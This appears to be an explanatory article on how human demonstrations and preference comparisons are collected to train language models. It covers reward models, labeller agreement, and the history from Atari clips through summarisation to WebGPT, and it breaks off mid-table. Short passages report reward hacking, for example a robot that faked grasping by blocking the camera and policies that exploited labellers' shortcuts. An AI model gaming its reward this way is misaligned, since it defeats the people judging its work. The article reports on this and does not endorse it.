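# Task formats for collecting human demonstrations and preferences to train language models

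## What people supply when a language model is trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on text people write for it and on their judgments of its output. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, a large pretrained model had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. A model with later training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

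People supply three things for this later training: prompts, demonstrations and judgments. A prompt is a request or question for the model to answer. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes, or a sequence of actions that a person carries out, for the model to imitate. A judgment is an evaluation of existing answers, usually ones a model produced. A labeller is anyone, paid or volunteer, who writes or judges text for training. Prompts also come from ordinary users.

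*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work treats as standard. The researchers built OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three steps. They trained a pretrained model on demonstrations, trained a second model to predict labellers' judgments, and used the second model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. RLHF is now only part of the training that follows pretraining. Another part is a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example the answer to a maths problem. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert describes model-written answers as the dominant material for the first step, training on demonstrations, with people still necessary for unfamiliar kinds of task such as work in healthcare and law.

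### One prompt through the pipeline

A labeller may invent an ordinary request, such as "My bike chain keeps slipping. What should I check first?", or a user may type it into a chatbot whose owner keeps it for training. At this point the record is a single piece of text.

A labeller then writes a good answer, which might begin "Check the chain for wear." The record now contains a prompt and an answer, and developers use it for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the answer token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the labeller's next token gets a probability of 0.2, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Developers usually calculate the loss on the answer alone,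 so the model learns to answer such a question but not to write it.

Good demonstrations take a lot of time to write, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there is seldom one correct answer for tone, politeness or creativity. Judging answers is easier than writing them, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives this ability as the reason to collect preferences.

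The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes two answers to a question about a slipping bicycle chain. Answer A explains how to measure the chain for wear and then inspect the sprockets. Answer B says that chains slip for many reasons and suggests visiting a shop. The labeller picks A. This choice is called a comparison, and its record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A labeller who puts four answers in order produces a ranking, which can be split into six comparisons, one for each pair.

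Developers use comparisons to train the reward model, which rates the quality of any answer with a single number. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs probabilities for words, with a layer that outputs one number.

Reinforcement learning then needs prompts and no further labels. The policy answers the bicycle question afresh, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm (InstructGPT used one named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labellers, and hard training against its score can turn up answers that score well for bad reasons, a failure that goes by the name of reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift away from the fine-tuned starting model:

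net reward = reward − β × ln(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

Suppose an answer scores 1.2, the policy has become ten times as likely to write it as the starting model was, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, which leaves a score of 0.97. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the cycle. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, considers these new comparisons important because models write differently and judgments of one model's answers apply imperfectly to another's.

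Best-of-n uses the same reward model without changing the policy. The policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers to the bicycle question score 0.4, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, the user gets the second. This takes n answers' worth of computing every time, and choosing the highest score also favors answers that the reward model has overrated. Even so, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a properly tuned version is optimal for winning comparisons, under mild conditions on the quality of both models. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers. This procedure, called rejection sampling, uses judgments to select demonstrations written by a model.

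Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model's.

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation of a library of training programs, sets out the record that each method takes:

| What the person does | What the record holds | What it can train |
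|---|---|---|
| Writes a prompt | Prompt | The policy, by reinforcement learning |
| Writes a demonstration | Prompt, answer | The policy, by supervised fine-tuning |
| Compares two answers | Prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer | A reward model, or the policy by DPO |
| Approves or disapproves of one answer | Prompt, answer, yes or no | The policy, by methods built for single verdicts |
| Marks each step of a solution | Prompt, list of steps, yes or no for each | A reward model that scores steps |

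Records of human demonstrations and preferences have no standard field for who judged, how sure the person was, or what the labelling instructions said. These factors affect the model only through the answers people wrote and the choices they made.

### From a choice to a number

A comparison says which answer is better, and a reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a reward r, which may be any number, turns this into

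P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

If the reward model gives bicycle answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a labeller picks A is 0.69. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice, so a vote for A gives a loss of 0.37, and a vote for B, which had a probability of 0.31, gives a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison shifts the rewards in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the answer the labeller did not choose, so in this example the less likely vote for B shifts them more than twice as far as a vote for A.

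The formula does not include how much better A was. In many labelling tasks, people rate the degree of their preference ("much better", "slightly better"), but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred before training. Meta used the degree in training its Llama 2 models, as a margin that the gap in rewards had to exceed, and dropped the margin for Llama 3 after the gains from it shrank.

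The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same probability, 0.69, and the same loss as rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make labellers' demonstrations average 0 before reinforcement learning began. DPO relies on the same fact. Its derivation rewrites the reward as a term based on a ratio of probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The second term is very hard to compute, but it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

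The lack of a fixed zero point in the reward scores does not affect best-of-n, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. It matters more in a variant of rejection sampling that Lambert describes, where developers pool the answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring answers overall. In the worked example, with five prompts and four answers to each, one prompt keeps two answers and another keeps none. This selection depends on how score levels differ between prompts, and the comparisons gave no direct information about those differences.

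A rating scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, and shows how good the answer is, not just whether it is better than another. Two answers rated 6 and 5 produce the same comparison as two rated 2 and 1, yet a developer would ship either of the first pair and neither of the second. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in a comparison may be plainly wrong, only less wrong than the other. Ratings also need only one answer at a time and allow comparison across prompts. However, they are harder for labellers, who have to apply the scale consistently throughout the day and in the same way as their colleagues. InstructGPT's labellers both ranked and rated answers. Their rankings trained the reward model, while their 1-to-7 ratings and yes-or-no marks for faults such as invented facts were used to evaluate the finished models.

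### How often labellers agree

The simplest check on judgments is to give the same items to two people and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which they give the same judgment. Ouyang and colleagues found a rate of 72.6% among the labellers who produced their training data. On a two-way choice, people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the raw rate makes the judgments look more reliable than they are.

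Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the standard correction for two labellers, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both labellers choose each option half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 75% agreement becomes (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each labeller instead chooses the first option 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.68 and the same 75% becomes 0.22. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two labellers.

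The correction for chance agreement is misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, reports that two labellers agreed on 97.75% of items where chance predicted 97.77%, for a kappa of −0.010. The labellers had seen almost no exceptions, so these figures are little evidence of whether they would recognise one. *RupeeBias* (2026) avoids this problem with a measure that treats all k options as equally likely, (k × agreement − 1) / (k − 1). For 75% agreement, this gives 0.5 with two options and 0.69 with five, since labellers are less likely to match by luck when there are more options. Comparisons mostly avoid the problem if the software shuffles which answer appears first, because each position should then win about half the time. The problem mainly affects yes-or-no labels for rare faults, such as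 violent content.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable, so 0.5 would fail. That standard is harsh for preferences, because even two labellers with identical tastes, each choosing A with the probability of 0.69 worked out above, would agree on the bicycle answers only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). For them to agree 75% of the time on a pair, the gap in rewards would have to be about 1.8. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. With 75 comparisons, that figure could easily be ten points off in either direction, but it suggests that not all disagreement is a difference of opinion.

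Some disagreement among labellers is a difference of opinion, and whether that counts as error depends on why the developer hired them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that agreement is a fair test when labellers apply the developer's own standard to new cases or report on a matter of fact. When they represent a population with varied views, a developer who screens out dissent discards some of the views the labelling was meant to collect.

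### The choices that make up a format

Every task format specifies who writes the prompts, what the labeller judges and how. The prompt writer may be a customer, a researcher or the labeller. Lambert lists as unresolved whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since they might reward flattery. The labeller sees one answer, two or a longer list, and judges whole answers, passages or single steps. They may simply pick an answer, use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or use an eight-point scale that doesn't allow a tie. Some labellers work from the text alone, while others have help such as a web browser, quoted sources or comments from another model. Labelling instructions define what counts as better. The same person may judge the same text differently when asked which answer best fits company policy than when asked what most people would find offensive,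 to take two of Coyne's examples.

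## Choosing between clips, continuations and summaries, 2017 to 2020

Developers of language models adopted the comparison task from research on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other programmed measure of success. Labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and trained the program to score well on the reward model while labelling continued.

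### Two clips and four buttons

*Learning through human feedback*, by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), includes a screenshot of two clips of the game Qbert side by side above four buttons: "left is better", "right is better", "it's a tie" and "can't tell". If the labeller chose one clip, it got the full weight in the training data. A tie gave each clip half the weight, which trained the reward model to bring its rewards for the two clips closer together. If the labeller clicked "can't tell", the software discarded the pair.

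This reward model scores every moment of play, and the sum of the scores over a clip replaces a text answer's single reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 0.05 and 0.95. A mistaken click on the worse clip then produces a loss of at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, whereas under the plain formula the loss grows without limit as the rewards get further apart.

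The labelling instructions were short. Labellers had to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only what they saw, ignoring, for example, how many lives a player had left. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. For the robots, the instructions ranked the goals. Labellers judged a hopping robot first on its movement to the right and used height to break ties. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first, and human choices made on this basis trained it better than simulated choices calculated from the task's true reward. But on most Atari games, human choices did slightly worse than the same number of simulated ones. The researchers suspected that this was due to labelling errors, differences between labellers and an uneven pace of work.

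A choice took three to five seconds on average. The robot tasks needed 700 choices each and the Atari games 5,500, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Labellers saw less than 1% of what the program did. The researchers taught a robot to do backflips in under an hour by making 900 choices themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward formula by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

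Labellers needed a moment to understand what was happening in a clip, so very short clips wasted their time, while long ones gave less information per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. This was still too short for Qbert, where brief clips can be confusing, and the program never learned to finish the first level from human choices.

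Labellers could also judge only what the camera showed. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help labellers judge depth. Stopping the labelling early caused another failure. In tests with simulated choices, a Pong player whose reward model had data only from early in training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that labelling has to continue as the policy changes.

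A comparison carries little information, at most one bit if there are two possible answers. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. They first trained their programs on human demonstrations and then used comparisons of clips, which typically halved the human time needed for a given level of play. Most of their experiments used simulated labellers. Choosing clips on which the reward model was uncertain could have saved labour, but it did no better than choosing at random.

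### Comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they gave no figures for this. They also used simulated labellers to test whether perfect scores would train the reward model as well as comparisons did. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, whose rewards vary widely in size, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

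In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured how consistently people judge text. Fourteen students compared pairs of English translations of German sentences, and 16 rated the same translations one at a time from 1 to 5. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also works for rating scales. Alpha was 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings. Adjusting for each person's tendency to score high or low raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28, but comparisons do not allow this adjustment.

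The students who compared translations matched their own earlier answers more often than those who rated them (0.51 against 0.40), though with so few people this difference could be chance. They found their task only slightly easier than the raters found theirs. Reward models learned more from the adjusted ratings than from the comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later objected that work on comparisons for summarisation and language modelling had not evaluated how reliable they were. That is too strong, since OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020 both report agreement rates, but neither tests comparisons against ratings. The case for comparisons over ratings was weaker than their wide adoption suggests, at least for short texts and a small group of careful raters.

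### The best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the task to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. The labeller read an excerpt from a book and four possible continuations, each about a sentence long. In one task, they picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in another, the most vividly descriptive. Offering four continuations instead of two spreads the time spent reading the excerpt over more options.

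An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped it because ratings made a large workforce hard to supervise. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as labellers got used to a changing model's output. If most scores were 7 or 8, a labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy that required little reading. Ratings did work in a smaller project that year. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers with a reward learned from 2,500 ratings of 500 summaries, and people preferred the results to those of leading systems trained on 287,000 human-written summaries.

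With four options, the reward model predicts each choice with the softmax formula, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(labeller picks answer b) = e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

The loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer the labeller picked. With only two answers, the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first contributes e¹, or 2.718, to the total and each of the others contributes e⁰, or 1, so the probability that a labeller picks the first is 2.718 / 5.718, or 0.475, and the loss if they do is 0.74. Each of the others has a probability of 0.175 and a loss of 1.74 if picked. A reward model that gave all four the same reward would have a loss of 1.39 whichever answer the labeller picked.

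Picking the best of four settles only three of the six comparisons that a full ranking would supply, because it leaves the losers unordered.

For style, 5,000 choices were enough, and 20,000 gave no better results. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. An accident during this work showed how directly labelling instructions can affect what a model writes. Labellers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. One night a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the penalty that kept the model near its starting point, so the text stayed fluent. By morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism that would let any labeller stop a training run.

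### How the summarisers learned to copy

Labellers made 60,000 choices between summaries. For each choice, they read a Reddit post or a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail, then picked the best of four summaries. The instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own. They described a bad one as including information that was not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear word for word in the article, but they did not mention copying from the text.

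The resulting policies summarised mainly by copying whole sentences. The table combines the copying figures in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) with the researchers' check of 30 summaries from each source.

| How the model was trained | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
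| On human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| On labellers' choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| On human-written summaries, then labellers' choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The models may have copied because it was the easiest way to be accurate. The original model copied occasionally, and the sentences it copied were usually true. Labellers chose those summaries, and reinforcement learning made copying more common. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The policy also copied selectively, opening with the article's first three words in 78% of news summaries, but in only 1.4% when the article began with a label such as "Winner:".

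Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked it even more when the summary was just the first three sentences of the text. The researchers read the human-written summaries and disagreed, finding them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies the source is much faster than checking whether it is right.

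Labellers who shared a shortcut would agree more with one another than with the researchers, and the agreement rates fit this account only loosely. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%, where chance would give 25%. Corrected for chance with four equally likely options, these rates are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.17. But these estimates come from only 100 items, and on the sentiment task labellers matched researchers (44%) more often than one another (38%).

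Ziegler and colleagues thought label quality was the limiting factor and that their collection method had lowered it. They collected labels online, with labellers judging the latest policy's output while it trained. This required answers within about 30 minutes. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, mixed in test items on which trusted labellers had agreed, but some of a careless worker's choices could already have been used to train the reward model by the time the worker was caught. A fault in any part of the system also stopped the rest.

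Fresh labels still improved the summaries. For both sources, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries about 65% of the time to those of a policy trained only on labels for the original model's output, though fresh labels made no difference for the style tasks. The researchers therefore recommended collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training, which leaves time to check them before use. They also suggested replacing the choice between summaries with a less ambiguous task, such as describing or correcting a fault in a summary. People may agree that a fault is real even if they disagree about which fault is worst.

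### The labelling procedure of 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models, batches of labels and a far more careful procedure. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* gives the workforce as about 80 people, who earned an hourly wage however many summaries they judged. That removed the direct financial reason to hurry. The work went as follows:

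1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and only then drafted instructions for everyone else.
2. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of items. On some of these they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who reached a minimum speed and agreement rate stayed on.
3. For each real item, the labeller read the summaries before the post and wrote a "naive interpretation" of each, meaning what it seemed to say to someone who did not know the story. This brought out ambiguities that a reader of the post might fill in without noticing.
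4. The labeller then compared two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.
5. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's items came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to calculate agreement and showed labellers where they had differed.
6. The researchers occasionally did the task again to check each labeller against themselves. They also answered questions in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

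The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They stated that there were no fixed rules for trading one off against another. In one hard case, a woman who grew up without her mother is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on wedding dresses, and also has trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both subjects but included doubts about trying on dresses, which she never expressed. The other described her fear of crying accurately but left out the rest. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

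The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeller preferred, not on how confident the labeller was. They used the confidence ratings when choosing between reward models. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time, and they compared the models using only labels above that level.

### Agreement, weak labels and drift

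On summaries from a single model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These ranges overlap, so labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Across all the work, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. After discussing a pair, researchers agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of their usual disagreement arose because one of them had missed something or weighed it differently, and that discussion could resolve it.

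Using the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeller had an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers on every pair, a majority of three would match them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labellers tended to go wrong on the same pairs. Collecting three labels also triples the cost, and the team usually bought one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

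Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Removing the labellers with poorer agreement did not help either. Kreutzer and colleagues did raise alpha for ratings from 0.28 to 0.51 by keeping only the eight most self-consistent of their 16 raters, but alpha measures agreement among the raters who remain. Stiennon and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward model, which also depends on how much data is left. At the scale of their study, halving the training set lowered accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

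Over a long project, labellers' standards may also shift as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, the team included comparisons between a fixed early model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often labellers preferred each. The proportion stayed roughly constant.

### Less copying, longer summaries

The new policies did not learn to rely on copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the overlap of word pairs between summary and post, and found 46% for their largest policy against 49% for the model it started from. Better labelling may not be the only reason. The 2020 policies started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and in 2019 fine-tuning of this kind had by itself cut the share of copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%.

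The labellers of 2019 had not been wholly wrong about news, since the new, carefully trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. The researchers judged the new labellers' decisions reasonable after looking at 20 cases with a large gap in scores. In these cases, 13 of the human-written summaries omitted a key point and 10 included information absent from the article, probably because the websites had written them as highlights to go under a headline. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying now did poorly, although the labellers of 2019 had preferred it to the human-written summaries 97% of the time.

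Length became the main complication. The researchers limited summaries to 48 tokens and trained on human-written ones of 24 to 48 tokens, but labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies moved towards the limit. To estimate the effect of length, they fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. With this adjustment, the largest policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries.

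The reward model exaggerated people's preference for longer summaries. The team asked labellers to improve summaries by editing them, then had other labellers compare the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, or 66% by the count in the paper's appendix. When the edit made the summary longer, both rates were about 89%.

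The main result was that a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size trained only on human-written summaries did so 43% of the time. In a 2020 LessWrong thread titled *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, nostalgebraist objected that the same labellers seemed to have supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts. A policy trained on someone's preferences should please that person more than one that was not. Ziegler and colleagues had called the same practice "perilous" in their own work. Labellers and researchers agreed closely, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because the researchers had trained the labellers to share their standard.

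Labelling the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues did not spend a similar number of hours collecting high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Their experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from comparing summaries and how much from paying for careful human work of any kind.

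## Answering questions with a browser and quoted sources, from 2021

A labeller can check a summary against the text it summarises, but checking an answer to a general question may mean researching the subject from scratch. OpenAI addressed this by having the model find and quote sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to look things up in a text-only web browser and then write a paragraph-length answer, with passages quoted from web pages as references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a collection of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations.

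### Showing the model how to browse

A pretrained model can read a web page and write a paragraph about it, but it has not learned the browser's commands. Text that is not a valid command has no effect but still counts as an action. Comparing answers cannot teach the model these commands, because a model that never issues a valid command never produces an answer to compare. The researchers therefore started with demonstrations, in which software recorded people's actions as they used the browser to answer questions.

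At each step, the model receives plain text containing the question, the passages quoted so far, a list of past actions, the visible part of the current web page and the number of actions left. The model has no other memory of earlier steps. It replies with one command. "Search", followed by a query, returns results from Microsoft Bing. Other commands open a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. Quoting saves the passage as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. The model can also end the browsing, either to write an answer or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial.

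One question was how to train the crows in a neighbourhood to bring gifts. The first command searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", and the second opened a page on a bird blog. The third quoted a sentence stating that only crows and their relatives are known to give gifts to humans, and the fourth returned to the search results. That left 96 actions, the next of which might have opened another result, such as a guide to making friends with crows.

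Labellers worked in a graphical version of the browser, with almost the same information and actions as the model. If they had relied on something missing from the model's text, the model would have had to learn to guess. Unlike the model, labellers did not see the list of past actions, which they could remember. They also scrolled one step at a time, and the software merged repeated scrolls into the longer ones available to the model.

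Every action in a demonstration becomes a training example. The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in all. Researchers later applied the same idea to recordings of people using a whole computer, which involve a much larger set of actions.

When the browsing ends, the model receives the question and the references it collected and writes the answer. Nakano and colleagues print the result for a randomly chosen question about why society considers certain words "bad". Their best model had quoted five passages from three websites. One, from a Vermont Public Radio page, explained that there is no single answer because each word has a different history. The answer made the same point in similar words and cited the passage. It cited only one other passage, from the same page, and gave no citation for its opening remark that everyone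 learns not to use certain words in public.

### Seven steps to a verdict

Demonstrations teach a model to browse and write as people do, but they do not directly train it to produce better answers. For that, the researchers collected 21,548 comparisons between answers with references. The labeller's task had seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer. A flag ends the task.
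2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are, where the answer relies on them.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how much support it has and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on their unsupported information, their irrelevant information, their coherence, and the usefulness of the information at each level of support.
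7. Weigh everything up and give a final verdict on overall usefulness.

Labellers made the comparisons in steps 6 and 7 on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. For the final verdict, the researchers asked them to use their judgment but to consider five things, in rough order of priority: any unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the core question, whether it offered other helpful information, how coherent it was, and how much irrelevant material it contained. In the answer about bad words, a labeller might have marked the claim about each word's history as supported by the radio page, and the uncited opening remark as common knowledge.

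A comparison took about 10 minutes, at least 120 times as long as a choice between two video clips in 2017. At that rate, the full set took about 3,600 hours. The final verdict was always compulsory, but most steps were compulsory only 10% of the time. Towards the end of the project, the researchers removed the flags, which they thought labellers were overusing, and made the comparisons of unsupported information and coherence compulsory too.

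Fifty-six people, most with at least an undergraduate degree, supplied the data, and five of them supplied about half of it. The researchers paid by the hour, gave each candidate a paid trial of a few hours and checked the results by hand. In surveys of those who completed at least 32 tasks, the vast majority said they enjoyed the work and felt fairly paid, though a significant minority found it repetitive.

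The researchers used only the final verdict for training, and merged "much better" with "better". A tie counted half for each answer, as it had with video clips. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks alongside the verdict, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The other steps may still have been worth doing, since checking every claim may make a labeller's verdict more careful, but Nakano and colleagues do not report a test of this.

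Labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. If one person called a tie and the other preferred an answer, that counted as half an agreement. These rates are close to those for summaries in 2020, even though the answers drew on several sources and most labellers could not have known the subjects well. Nakano and colleagues say references made the judgments more consistent. This is plausible, but they don't report an agreement rate for the same answers without references, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

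### Judging support instead of truth

The labellers judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, without doing research of their own. Nakano and colleagues considered independent fact-checking too difficult and subjective, because claims can be technical or vague and checking them often takes expertise even with a search engine. It is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with a quoted passage. The researchers had also found that labellers struggled to spot subtle invented statements, so they did not directly measure how often their model made them.

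This choice replaces one hard question with several smaller ones. OpenAI's announcement of the project lists what makes a source reliable, which claims are too obvious to need support, and how to weigh accuracy against qualities such as coherence. The researchers settled these points in their instructions but did not expect everyone to agree. They also doubted that the model had learned much of this nuance, since it still made basic errors.

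### What the demonstrations and comparisons achieved

The best model was the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone. It produced 64 answers to each question, browsing separately for each, and a reward model selected the best one (best-of-64). Labellers preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, with a 58% win rate over the fine-tuned model's single answers, and it added little when combined with best-of-n.

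Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can assess what it found afterward. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers from reinforcement learning.

By rough extrapolation, getting the same improvement from demonstrations alone would have taken more than 50 times as many. Doubling their number raised the average reward by about 0.13, which on the Bradley-Terry scale is equivalent to a 53% win rate over the earlier policy. A 68% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.75, or nearly six doublings if the trend held. This estimate leaves out the computation needed for best-of-64.

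The model had a 56% win rate over people, but OpenAI describes the factual accuracy of the two sets of answers as similar. The model also had the same advantage as the summarisers of 2020, because it was tested with the same procedure used to collect its training comparisons. The demonstrators had worked to very similar criteria, which makes the comparison fairer, but unlike the model, they did not get 64 attempts at each answer.

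### Detailed and minimal instructions

The researchers ran a second test against the highest-voted Reddit answers to see how people who did not know these criteria would judge the model's answers. They hired new labellers, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the references and citations from the model's answers.

| | Test against demonstrators | Test against Reddit |
|---|---|---|
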